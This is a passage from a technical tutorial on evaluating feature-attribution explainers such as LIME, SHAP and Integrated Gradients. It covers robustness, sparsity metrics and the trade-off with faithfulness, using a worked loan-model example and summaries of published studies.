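Suppose LIME's weights for a loan applicant average 1.2 for savings, 0.8 for income, 0.03 for age, 0.02 for years at the address and 0.01 for credit cards, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Savings, income and age are far enough apart from each other, so k is 3. But age is only a tenth of a standard deviation ahead of years at the address, so it ranks third largely by luck. The definition doesn't account for this because it compares the top k features only with each other, not with the next feature in the ranking.

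Conti and colleagues also test groups of features by comparing every feature in the top k with every feature outside it. In the loan example, the top one and the top two pass this test, but the top three fail. The group test is better if an interface shows a short list and users care mainly about which features are on it. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, LIME's top six features formed a clearly separate group for about 60% of inputs, but its top four did for only about 30%. An interface for that model would do better to show six features than four.

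When both explainers used the same number of samples to explain a random forest, SHAP ranked more of the top features reliably than LIME did for all 50 inputs on two of four tabular datasets. On the heart disease data, SHAP did better for 64% of inputs and LIME for 26%, with ties for the rest. The number of reruns made little difference, although using five made the features of one dataset look more separate than they were.

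These results depend on the amount of computation allowed. On the two datasets where SHAP always won, it had enough samples to make its weights nearly identical between runs, so adding samples is the first thing to try when k is low. A high k doesn't show that the ranking is right, as Conti and colleagues acknowledge. An explainer that ignores its input can get a perfect score here too.

### Restrict the changes to realistic inputs

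A 30-year-old applicant who still lives where they were born has spent 30 years at that address. If we add independent noise to age and to years at the address, half of the perturbed copies will have lived there longer than they have been alive. The training data contained no such people, so nothing constrained the model's behaviour on them, and an unstable explanation for them matters little.

Vascotto and colleagues avoid most such cases by moving each input towards real data. They group real records into clusters of about ten and represent each cluster by its most central member. To make a neighbour, they pick the central record of a nearby cluster and move the input's numerical features towards it, by default 5% of the way. Each categorical feature also has a chance, 5% by default, of taking the central record's value. Impossible combinations can still occur, because copying one category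 without another could produce a record that lists someone as both a husband and unmarried.

They applied this to neural networks on eight tabular datasets. Their explanation was a ranking that combined Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. They generated 100 neighbours for each input and left out those whose predicted class differed from the input's. The robustness score was the average rank correlation between the input's explanation and those of the remaining neighbours.

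Realistic neighbours gave higher average scores than random noise, both for the combined ranking and for each explainer, but the realistic changes may also have been smaller. With the default settings, the random version changes a category to a different value 5% of the time. The realistic version copies a value 5% of the time, and the copied value is often the same as the original. To isolate the effect of realism, an evaluator should compare realistic and random neighbours at equal distances from the input.

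Many explanations remained unstable even under realistic changes. The next table gives the share of test inputs that scored below 0.80. It also shows how often three networks of different sizes but similar accuracy disagreed about the predicted class.

| Dataset | Inputs scoring below 0.80 | Networks disagree on inputs scoring 0.80 or more | Networks disagree on inputs scoring below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
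| Ocean | 15.3% | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| Beans | 18.2% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Cancer | 26.0% | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| Bank | 27.7% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| Heloc | 28.0% | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Adult | 29.5% | 6.2% | 19.3% |
| White wine | 66.0% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Mushroom | 98.8% | 0% | 0% |

On Heloc, Adult and Bank, the networks disagreed more than twice as often where explanations were unstable. The training data apparently allow several models in those regions, which suggests that the model is at least part of the cause. Beans showed no such pattern, and the Cancer figure is based on a single disagreement among 13 inputs.

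All three networks classified the Mushroom dataset perfectly, yet nearly every explanation counted as unstable. Vascotto and colleagues attribute this to using the same threshold for every dataset, but a lower threshold would only change which explanations count as unstable. The size of the input changes is a more likely cause. Each of the 21 categorical features had a 15% chance of taking another record's value, so a typical neighbour had about three copied values. That is not a small change, even if some of those values matched the originals.

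Vascotto and colleagues also flag inputs that score above 0.80 when similar inputs in a separate validation set score below 0.80. A good score for a flagged input is somewhat suspect. They flagged 26.5% of the white wine inputs this way.

Keeping only neighbours with an unchanged prediction does not ensure that they are realistic. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Data-Driven Explanations Robust Against Out-of-Distribution Data?* that explanations can become unreliable when the data shift away from the training distribution, even where the model still predicts correctly.

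### Run the explainer on a linear model

A linear model responds to each feature in the same way everywhere, so it can't cause an abrupt change. The evaluator can train one on the same data, run the explainer with the same settings and neighbours, and measure how much the explanation's weights change.

The expected max-sensitivity depends on the explainer. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, so its max-sensitivity should be 0. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's difference from its average, so its weights change with the input. If the model is 2 × savings + income and the radius is 0.1, SHAP's max-sensitivity should be 0.2. An evaluator who expected 0 would mistake this result for a fault, although it follows from SHAP's definition.

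When LIME explains a linear model, it should return the same coefficients for every input if it fits them directly to the feature values. But for tabular data, its public software by default first sorts each numerical feature into four bins. This binning alone can noticeably change an applicant's weights when their income crosses the edge of a bin, even though the linear model is the same on both sides.

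An explainer that passes this check may still contribute to the bad score. In the two-feature experiment by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, LIME and SHAP were stable on the linear classifier and unstable on the network, which could mean that the network's behavior changed between nearby inputs or that the explainers exaggerated small bends in it. Subhash and colleagues note that robustness depends partly on the model's curvature, but that an explanation can also change more rapidly than the model.

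For SHAP, a simple bound helps to tell sampling error from changes in the model's output. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and that fixed values stand in for missing features. Each Shapley weight is an average of differences between two outputs. Each output can change by at most L times the distance, so the weight can change by at most 2L times the distance. Any larger change must come from sampling error. In the loan model L is 2, so no weight can move by more than 0.4 within a radius of 0.1. SHAP's max-sensitivity for the borderline applicant was 0.23, well below that limit.

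*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* derives upper bounds for the wider family of explainers that remove features, and its experiments show that making the model smoother makes their explanations more robust. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* gives related guarantees for the explainers SHAP, RISE and CXPlain when the model is smooth between most nearby inputs.

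An explanation that changes much more than its model must also be unfaithful to it somewhere. Yeh and colleagues define the infidelity of an explanation as how badly it predicts the way the output responds to changes in the input. When the explanation is much more sensitive than the model, the worst infidelity in a small neighbourhood is at least as large as the difference between the two sensitivities.

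### Compare the model's outputs and gradients

Comparing outputs takes two runs of the model, but it misses many important cases. For example, if the borderline loan applicant's savings fall from 4.51 to 4.50 and income rises from 4.49 to 4.51, the score stays at 9.02 while the gradient flips. If the software gives no access to gradients, the evaluator can nudge each feature in turn and record how the output changes. For a random forest, the nudges must be large enough to cross some thresholds, because the output is flat between them.

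Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how common such changes are in image classifiers. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and three explainers: the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Randomly shifting every pixel up or down by 8, on a scale that usually has 256 levels, left the predicted class and the network's confidence almost unchanged. Yet on average, fewer than 300 of each explainer's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Changes chosen to disrupt the explanations as much as possible had a much larger effect, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disrupt.

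Random noise changed the heatmaps less than the result suggests. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, two unrelated lists of 1,000 pixels would share only about 20, so a good deal of the ranking may have survived. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise altered local patches of the heatmaps but didn't substantially change their overall shape. Worst-case changes did plainly visible damage, sometimes moving the highlighted region to another part of the picture.

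They attribute the difference between the explanations to the network, because the gradient correctly describes how the network responds to each of the two photographs, and the two responses differ. They also compared the direction in input space that changes the explanation fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest, for 1,000 small images. The two directions were largely unrelated, so a steady output is poor evidence of a steady explanation.

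Part of their theoretical account doesn't fit the result, though. They start with a simple model, S = g(w·x), which applies a curve g to a linear score. They show that the relative change in its gradient can grow with the number of features, because many tiny changes to the input add up. But the gradient is g′(w·x) times w, so all its entries grow or shrink by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can only change in a model that combines several such curves, as a neural network does.

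*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller account. Inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns sharply too, although the output stays the same. In the loan model, the contour for a score of 9.02 consists of two straight lines that meet at a right angle where savings and income are both 4.51, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees there.

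To get a finite bound for networks with ReLU units, which have many such corners, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a rounded version, called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A large β gives a tight corner and a small β a gentle bend. For the gradient n, rescaled to length 1, they prove that any two nearby points p and q on the same surface satisfy

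$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)\le\beta\,C\,d(p,q)$$

Here λ_max is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the distance measured along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. Two inputs that are close in a straight line may be far apart along a folded surface, and the bound then allows a large change between them.

An evaluator can test whether ReLU corners caused a bad robustness score by rounding them off. Lowering β makes the corners rounder, and if the score then improves sharply, corners near the input were probably the cause. The loan model, 2 × income plus twice the ReLU of savings minus income, has one corner. With β = 100, the borderline applicant's gradient is (1.76, 0.24, 0, 0, 0), and with β = 1 it is (1.01, 0.99, 0, 0, 0). The rounded model's local Lipschitz estimate can never exceed β, so with β = 1 it is at most 1, compared with about 200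 for the original model. Each explanation still takes only one forward and one backward pass.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, likewise trace noisy gradients to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes depend on individual pixels. Training can reduce the curvature. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the surfaces that separate one predicted class from another in image classifiers. These surfaces were flatter after adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to fool it. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy. The boundaries also curved more in the directions that most easily change the prediction than in random directions. This evidence is indirect, because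 Paiton and colleagues did not measure explanations and a boundary between classes is not the contour that runs through the input. Still, if the model is the cause, adversarial training looks reasonable to try.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model gives robust explanations "for free". The kind of model robustness required depends on the explanation method. A steady output is enough to limit changes in SHAP's weights, as the bound above showed, but gradient explanations also need the model's slope to be steady. The loan model's gradient, for example, flips even though its output is steady.

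Tan and Tian show that when a model isn't robust, blending its outputs over nearby inputs makes the explanations strictly more robust, though they may become less faithful. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends partly on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe a hypothetical image classifier that relies on both the object in the picture and background noise, with different noisy pixels mattering in different images. An engineer debugging this classifier needs to see those pixels, even though they make the explanation unstable. Someone who wants to learn about the objects is better off with an explanation that leaves those pixels out and is more stable than the model.

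## How to count non-zero weights, and what the count misses

An explanation that puts weight on three features takes less time to read than one that puts weight on three hundred. This is the reason for counting non-zero weights. For an explanation φ with d weights, the count C and the non-zero fraction F are

$$C(\phi)=\bigl|\{i:\phi_i\neq 0\}\bigr|,\qquad F(\phi)=\frac{C(\phi)}{d}$$

For the loan applicant with savings of 5 and income of 4, the gradient is (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the count is 1 and the fraction is 0.2. The SHAP values are (6, 4, 0, 0, 0), so the count is 2 and the fraction is 0.4.

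Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, argue that people can't process much information at once, so an explanation that uses every feature may be faithful but too hard to understand. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, give the example of a loan decision, which customers and regulators want explained in simple terms. Neither paper tested whether people do better with fewer weights, though other researchers have.

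### Where to set the threshold

The loan model's gradient is exactly zero for age and the other two features that don't appear in the formula. In a trained network, almost every feature has some effect on the output, so almost every gradient weight differs from zero, even if only by a billionth. This can happen in the loan model too if we smooth its corner with softplus, as in the previous section. With β = 100, the income weight of the applicant above changes from zero to about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which doubles the non-zero fraction to 0.4 if we count exactly. A computer may round this weight to zero, depending on how the code arranges the calculation.

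Evaluators therefore count only the weights whose size exceeds a threshold τ:

$$F_\tau(\phi)=\frac{1}{d}\,\bigl|\{i:|\phi_i|>\tau\}\bigr|$$

The choice of threshold τ can determine which of two explanations looks sparser. For example, an uneven explanation with weights (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and an even one with five weights of 0.20 and five zeros both have a non-zero fraction of 0.5. At τ = 0.05, the uneven explanation's fraction drops to 0.3 and the even one's stays at 0.5, so the uneven one looks sparser. At τ = 0.25, the fractions are 0.2 and 0, so the even one looks sparser.

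A fixed threshold also favours explainers that return small numbers. To prevent this, the evaluator can divide every weight by the sum of their absolute values, which turns the weights into shares of the total. But with a threshold of 5% of the total, at most 19 features can count. If an explanation spreads its weight evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, no pixel reaches the threshold and the explanation gets a perfect score of 0. Dividing by the largest weight is safer because the top feature then always counts. With a threshold of 5% of the largest weight, the uneven explanation keeps four weights and scores 0.4.

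DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists a measure that avoids choosing a single threshold by computing the explanation's size at many thresholds and taking the area under the resulting curve. If we divide each weight by the largest and let the threshold run from 0 to 1, the area is 0.2 for the uneven explanation and 0.5 for the even one. Dividing by the total instead doesn't work, because the area under the curve for the fraction of weights above the threshold is then 1/d for every explanation.

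For a random explainer, the reruns from the previous section can provide a threshold below which a weight counts as zero. In the LIME example there, a threshold of two standard deviations leaves only savings and income, so the fraction of non-zero weights is 0.4. Without a threshold, the fraction would be 1, although three of the weights are probably noise.

### When the user sets the number of weights

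LIME lets the user choose K, the number of features that get a weight. The loan explanation has a non-zero fraction of 0.4 if K is 2, and 1 if K is 5. The fraction is K/d, so the user's choice of K determines it. If a comparison shows that LIME is sparser than SHAP, the first thing to check is the value of K. Keeping only SHAP's K largest weights would make it equally sparse. A better comparison gives both explainers the same K and measures something else, such as faithfulness.

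The general formula for LIME that Subhash and colleagues discuss has no fixed K. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)+\lambda\,\Omega(\phi)$$

where the first term measures how badly the explanation fits the model near the input, and Ω can be the number of non-zero coefficients. Here λ is the setting. The count is slightly more informative in this case, because for the same λ it can differ between inputs: an input that needs more features for a good fit gets more. But the average count still depends on λ.

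Some evaluations keep only a fixed percentage of the weights, such as the largest 20%. The non-zero fraction is then 0.2 for any explanation with enough non-zero weights, so reporting it is pointless.

### Count or fraction

The count of non-zero weights is a better measure of reading effort than the fraction, because the fraction also depends on the total number of features. Ten non-zero weights give a fraction of 0.1 with 100 features and 0.00001 with a million, but the user has ten weights to read either way. With a million features, a fraction of 0.1 means 100,000 non-zero weights, which is too many to read.

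The fraction also improves when the data gains columns that the model doesn't use. If the lender adds five such columns, the gradient's fraction falls from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the number of non-zero weights stays the same. When several explainers explain the same input, the fraction and the count rank them identically, so the choice of measure only matters for comparisons between datasets or inputs of different sizes.

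Neither number allows a comparison with other forms of explanation. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) points out that researchers usually count non-zero coefficients in linear models but nodes in decision trees, and that five coefficients are not comparable with five nodes.

### Which unit to count

The unit that receives a weight can be a pixel or a region in an image, or a word or a fragment of a word in a text. Saifullah and colleagues add up the weights within each word and within each square patch of an image before they compare explainers. Otherwise, explainers that work by removing whole words or patches would get better complexity scores than gradients just because their units are coarser.

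Using coarser units can increase the fraction of weights that are non-zero, but not their count. A 224 × 224 pixel image contains 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. If exactly one pixel in each patch has a non-zero weight, the count is 196 for both pixels and patches, but the fraction is 0.004 for pixels and 1 for patches.

Positive and negative weights can also cancel out when they are added up. If two pixels in a patch have weights of 0.3 and −0.3 and the rest have weights of zero, the patch gets a weight of zero, although both pixels affect the output. Adding up absolute values prevents this, but then the explanation no longer shows whether the patch raises or lowers the output.

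For tabular data with categorical features, the share of non-zero weights depends on whether you count features or columns. Chalasani and colleagues used a mushroom dataset with 22 categorical features. They gave each possible value of a feature its own column, for about 120 columns in total. Each mushroom has a 1 in only 22 of them, and their explainer, Integrated Gradients, gives zero weight to any column that contains 0. So at most 22 of about 120 weights can be non-zero, a share of about 0.18, even if the model uses all 22 features. Counting features instead would give a share of 1 in that case.

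A unit can also be a concept, such as "striped", which may summarise thousands of pixels. DFKI suggests counting the concepts whose relevance exceeds a threshold. An explanation with three concepts is short, but the count doesn't include the user's effort to understand what each concept means.

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) recommends scoring the units separately from the explainer. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Good units reveal little about the original input but a lot about the prediction. In one experiment, a model identified the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible from ten measurements of their writing. Sorting each measurement into a few ranges made the units much simpler, cutting the information about the original measurements from 8.80 to 0.92, while the information about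 the prediction fell only from 0.49 to 0.41.

But these averages can miss a bad individual explanation. When Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez replaced three randomly chosen measurements with a meaningless value, the information about the prediction was still 0.51, but LIME's explanation of the example they examined was wrong.

### Shared and hidden weight

Suppose the lender records both income and taxable income, and the two are almost always equal. One model might use only income, while another uses the average of the two. Their scores would be nearly identical for every real applicant, but when income determines the score, the gradient has one non-zero weight for the first model and two for the second. With six features, the fractions are 0.17 and 0.33. The higher fraction correctly shows that the second model uses both columns, but that model's decisions are no harder to understand.

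The explainer can also split the weight between related features. Anyone who knows taxable income also knows income, so a version of SHAP that takes this into account gives both features the same weight, even if the model uses only one of them, while a version that treats the features as independent gives the unused one zero. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez call these options "true to the data" and "true to the model" when they describe the same choice for their own scores. An evaluator should check which version the software uses before comparing counts.

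A cap on the number of weights has the opposite effect. If the model averages the two incomes but the explanation can include only one, it will omit the other, and someone might conclude that taxable income doesn't matter. It is usually best to add up the weights of nearly identical features and count them as one.

A feature can also get zero weight because of the reference input. Integrated Gradients scales each feature's weight by the difference between its values in the input and the reference, so a feature with the same value in both always gets zero. If a lender turns someone down for having no savings, and the reference applicant also has no savings, then savings gets zero weight, and the explanation is sparser because it leaves out the reason for the decision.

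Something like this may have happened in *GANMEX* (2020), which used Integrated Gradients to explain why an image classifier chose one class over another. With an all-zero reference, the heatmaps were about as sparse as those of the best methods. *GANMEX* suggests this was partly because the reference had wrongly hidden some key features. That suspicion is based only on example images, but it is a good reason to check faithfulness before rewarding sparsity.

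### Entropy and the Gini index

The count treats weights of 0.50 and 0.01 alike. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that even a list of the top few features should have distinct rather than uniform weights. Two scores measure how distinct the weights are, and neither needs a threshold.

Bhatt and colleagues use entropy. They convert the weights to shares p and compute

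$$p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|},\qquad H(\phi)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the weight and ln d when all d features have equal weight, so lower means simpler. It is 1.17 for the uneven explanation and 1.61 for the even one. These numbers are easier to interpret as powers of e: e^1.17 is 3.2 and e^1.61 is 5, so the uneven explanation is as spread out as one with about three equal weights. Bhatt and colleagues combined several explanations of a handwritten 4 and reduced the entropy from 3.69, for the best single explainer, to 3.21. That is a reduction from the equivalent of 40 equally weighted pixels to about 25.

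Chalasani and colleagues use the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. The evaluator sorts the absolute weights from smallest to largest, so that $|\phi|_{(k)}$ is the k-th smallest, and computes

$$G(\phi)=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|\phi|_{(k)}}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

A higher Gini index means a sparser explanation, and equal weights give 0. Chalasani and colleagues write that a single non-zero weight gives 1, but their formula gives 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of features, so the result for ten features is 0.9. The difference is negligible for images but not for tables with few features. The loan gradient is as sparse as possible, yet its Gini index is only 0.80.

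| Score | Uneven explanation | Even explanation | Loan gradient | Loan SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero count | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Non-zero fraction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fraction with more than 5% of the total weight | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Entropy (lower is sparser) | 1.17 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Adding zeros to an explanation doesn't change its entropy or its count of non-zero weights, but it does change its Gini index and its non-zero fraction. If we add 90 zeros to the even explanation, its entropy is still 1.61, but its Gini index rises from 0.50 to 0.95. When all the non-zero weights are equal, the Gini index is exactly one minus the non-zero fraction.

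The Gini index can be high because of the input. Most of an MNIST image is black, and Chalasani and colleagues note that even an ordinary model's explanations are fairly sparse on such data. They compared training methods by how much each raised the index above an ordinary model's. This comparison is sensible for any dataset with many empty features.

An explanation with even weights isn't obviously harder to understand, since "These five features matter equally" is a short sentence. If a model averages five features, equal weights are also correct, and an explanation with lower entropy would be misleading. Subhash and colleagues caution that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity.

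Scores also depend on the software. BEExAI's *Metrics*, the documentation of an evaluation library, describes standardising the entropy by the number of features, d, to get a score between 0 and 1. If that means dividing by d, an explanation with ten equally weighted features scores 0.23 and one with 50,176 scores 0.0002, so the much longer explanation looks far simpler. Dividing by ln d would give both a score of 1.

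*Metrics*, from another library, PnPXAI, cites Bhatt and colleagues but describes a different calculation, the entropy of a ten-bin histogram of the weights. If the bins run from the smallest weight to the largest, the uneven explanation has seven weights in the lowest bin and three in bins of their own, for an entropy of 0.94. The even explanation has five weights in each of two bins, for an entropy of 0.69. The even explanation therefore counts as simpler, the reverse of the original result. An evaluator can catch this kind of reversal by first running the software on these two vectors.

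### Effective complexity

None of the scores so far requires the model. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose one that does, effective complexity, which is the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the output within a tolerance ε:

$$k^*=\min\Bigl\{k:\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x),\,f(x_{T_k},X_{\text{rest}})\bigr)\bigr]<\varepsilon\Bigr\}$$

T_k is the set of k features with the largest absolute weights. The evaluator holds these features at their actual values, draws random values for the rest, and measures the average error ℓ in the output. If the error is too large, the evaluator adds the next feature in the ranking and repeats the measurement.

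For the loan applicant with savings of 5 and income of 4, the gradient ranks savings first. If we hold savings fixed and draw incomes evenly between 0 and 10, incomes above 5 raise the score and the average error is 2.5. With a tolerance of 1, we have to hold income fixed as well, so the effective complexity is 2, although the gradient has only one non-zero weight. If incomes only range from 0 to 6, the average error is 0.17 and holding savings fixed is enough. The result also depends on how the code breaks ties, because the gradient gives zero weight to income, age and the other remaining features. If the code ranks income last, the effective complexity for incomes between 0 and 10 is 5.

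Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested effective complexity on a news item about alleged mercenaries, which a neural network had sorted by topic. The gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients each gave 25 non-zero weights, about one for every word and punctuation mark, so the count couldn't distinguish them. Their effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6. The researchers then kept that number of top words for each explainer and replaced the rest with random words. The predicted topic stayed the same in 77%, 75% and 76% of cases, so the six words from Integrated Gradients did about as well as the gradient's seventeen. The test used a single text, and the tolerance was evidently loose, since the predicted topic changed in about a quarter of the altered versions.

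Their other test used a formula with six inputs, two of which have no effect:

$$f(x)=\tfrac23 e^{x_0+x_1}-x_3\sin(x_2)+x_2$$

At the chosen point, all three explainers correctly gave four non-zero weights. The gradient's effective complexity was 3, because x₃ is 0.99 there and the two terms with x₂ nearly cancel. Changing x₂ moves the output by less than 0.17, compared with a total of about 1.4. Integrated Gradients needed all four features because it ranked x₀, an important feature, below x₂ and x₃.

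A high effective complexity can mean either that the model relies on many features or that the explainer ranked them badly, so the metric is partly a measure of faithfulness. Evaluators can separate the two by comparing explainers on the same model and input, since the model then relies on the same features in each case. Computing effective complexity also requires running the model many times.

The name "effective complexity" can also be misleading. In Quantus, a popular evaluation library, it is the number of weights above a threshold, calculated without using the model.

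### Where the weights lie in an image

Shuffling the pixels of a heatmap can turn a clear outline into scattered dots without changing the heatmap's count, entropy or Gini index. An older measure in DFKI's list, the explanation's compressed file size, depends somewhat on arrangement because smooth regions compress well. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a direct measure of arrangement, Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*.

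MST-C first keeps the 20% of pixels with the largest absolute weights. It then finds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that connects all of these pixels, and the convex hull, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The score is

$$\text{MST-C}=\sqrt{h^2+w^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{A}}\cdot\frac{n}{L}$$

where h and w are the height and width of the image, A is the area of the hull, n is the number of pixels kept and L is the total length of the links. Higher means more compact. For nine pixels in a 3 × 3 block, L is 8 and A is 4. If we move them apart so that neighbours are 10 pixels from each other, L is 80 and A is 400, and the score falls to a hundredth of its value. All the older scores would be unchanged.

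Mesgari and colleagues computed MST-C for 250 photographs and three networks. GradCAM, which enlarges a coarse map from a late layer of the network, scored highest, with 265 on one network and 198 on another. Integrated Gradients and SHAP produced speckled heatmaps and scored between 116 and 122. These published scores are about 100 times what the formula gives. MST-C correlated with the Gini index, by up to 0.85 for one combination of explainer and network, so the two often give similar rankings.

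The paper shows what MST-C adds by presenting pairs of heatmaps that score similarly on an older measure. The most striking pair has effective complexities of 50,172 and 50,176, as computed by Quantus, but MST-C scores of 161 and 125. The images have 50,176 pixels, so the threshold was low enough for almost every pixel to count. A higher threshold might have separated the two heatmaps without MST-C. The pairs matched on entropy or the Gini index are fairer comparisons, and their MST-C scores differed less.

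MST-C always keeps the same share of pixels, so it doesn't measure how many weights are non-zero and can only complement the count. MST-C also showed no consistent correlation with a faithfulness score, so a compact heatmap may still be wrong.

In their abstract, Mesgari and colleagues present MST-C as a measure of which heatmaps people find legible, but they ran no user study and list one as future work. They also acknowledge that MST-C is biased towards blobs. In one test, they blurred an explainer's heatmaps in steps by spreading the weight evenly within larger and larger regions. MST-C was highest at the tenth step, but the researchers thought the heatmaps looked best at around the first.

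## Why robustness, sparsity and faithfulness conflict

An explainer that returns the same vector for every input is perfectly robust, and if that vector is all zeros, it is also perfectly sparse. A user learns nothing about a particular decision from such an explainer. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives the all-zero explanation as an example that is trivially easy to understand and completely wrong. The paper puts a full trace of the model's computation at the other extreme, because it is as correct as an explanation can be and probably the hardest to understand.

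The same paper argues that a correct explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. Suppose a lender uses a decision tree that first checks whether the applicant is under 40, then scores younger applicants on savings and older ones on income. Two applicants born a few days apart can fall on different sides of that split and be scored by different rules, so an explainer that gives both the same weights is wrong about at least one of them. Zhou and colleagues add that explanations which vary slowly are easier to understand whether or not they are correct, so users may well prefer the wrong one.

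A constant explanation can be correct. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, and "only savings and income matter" is true of the whole loan model from the earlier examples. As Subhash and colleagues point out, robustness doesn't apply to an explanation of the model as a whole, because such an explanation doesn't depend on the input. A constant explanation is a problem when it is meant to explain individual decisions and the reasons for those decisions differ. A robustness or sparsity score is therefore meaningful only at a stated level of faithfulness, and ranking two explainers on either score is fair only if they are about equally faithful.

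### Five explanations of one applicant

The conflict is easy to calculate for the borderline applicant, who has savings of 4.51 and income of 4.49. We can measure faithfulness by the Euclidean distance between the explanation and the gradient, called the "gradient mismatch". *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) uses the square of this distance.

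The usual way to make an explanation more robust is smoothing, which means averaging the explanations of many nearby inputs. SmoothGrad, a popular explainer, averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the noise changes only the difference between savings and income, by an amount spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Savings are then larger in 52% of the copies and income in 48%, so the average gradient is (1.04, 0.96, 0, 0, 0).

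The table compares this with the raw gradient and three cruder explanations. The radius for max-sensitivity is 0.1, as before. The last column gives the mismatch for a second applicant, whose savings and income are swapped.

| Explanation | Non-zero fraction | Max-sensitivity | Gradient mismatch | Mismatch after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient: (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
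| Smoothed gradient: (1.04, 0.96, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Smoothed gradient, larger weight only: (1.04, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Always (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Always (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The fourth row is the most likely to mislead an evaluator. An explainer that always outputs "savings" is perfectly faithful, perfectly robust and as sparse as the gradient when tested only on the first applicant. Its error appears only when the test set includes people whose income is larger.

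No explainer can do well on both robustness and gradient mismatch here. For any explanation φ and any two inputs x and y with gradients g(x) and g(y),

$$\|g(x)-g(y)\|\le\|g(x)-\phi(x)\|+\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|+\|\phi(y)-g(y)\|$$

This is the triangle inequality. Going from one gradient to the other through the two explanations can't be shorter than going directly. If x and y lie on opposite sides of the tie, the left side is 2.83, so the two mismatches and the change in the explanation must add up to at least 2.83. For the raw gradient, this total is all change. For the constant "savings" explanation, it is all mismatch on one side, and for the smoothed gradient, nearly half is mismatch on each side. The all-zero explanation has a total mismatch of 4, more than the minimum, so it is a poor choice even for someone who cares only about robustness.

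A wider smoothing range buys more robustness. If the difference varies by up to w in each direction, the smoothed weights are 1 + 0.02/w and 1 − 0.02/w. As long as w is above about 0.12,

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}=\frac{0.2}{w},\qquad \text{mismatch}=\sqrt2\left(1-\frac{0.02}{w}\right)$$

Doubling w from 0.5 to 1 halves the max-sensitivity to 0.2, while the mismatch rises only from 1.36 to 1.39. For this applicant, the first bit of smoothing causes most of the loss in faithfulness.

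Smoothing does not change the explanation for most other applicants. Anyone whose savings exceed their income by more than $5,000 still gets (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) at w = 0.5, because savings remain larger in every copy. If the gaps in a test set are spread evenly between −5 and 5, the average mismatch is only 0.07. An evaluator who reports only this average will conclude that smoothing barely reduces faithfulness, although the mismatch reaches 1.41 at the tie.

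### Why a short list has to jump

In the third row of the table, we smooth the gradient and then keep only the larger weight. The non-zero fraction returns to 0.2, but the max-sensitivity rises from 0.40 to 1.62 because the explanation again has to switch from savings to income at the tie.

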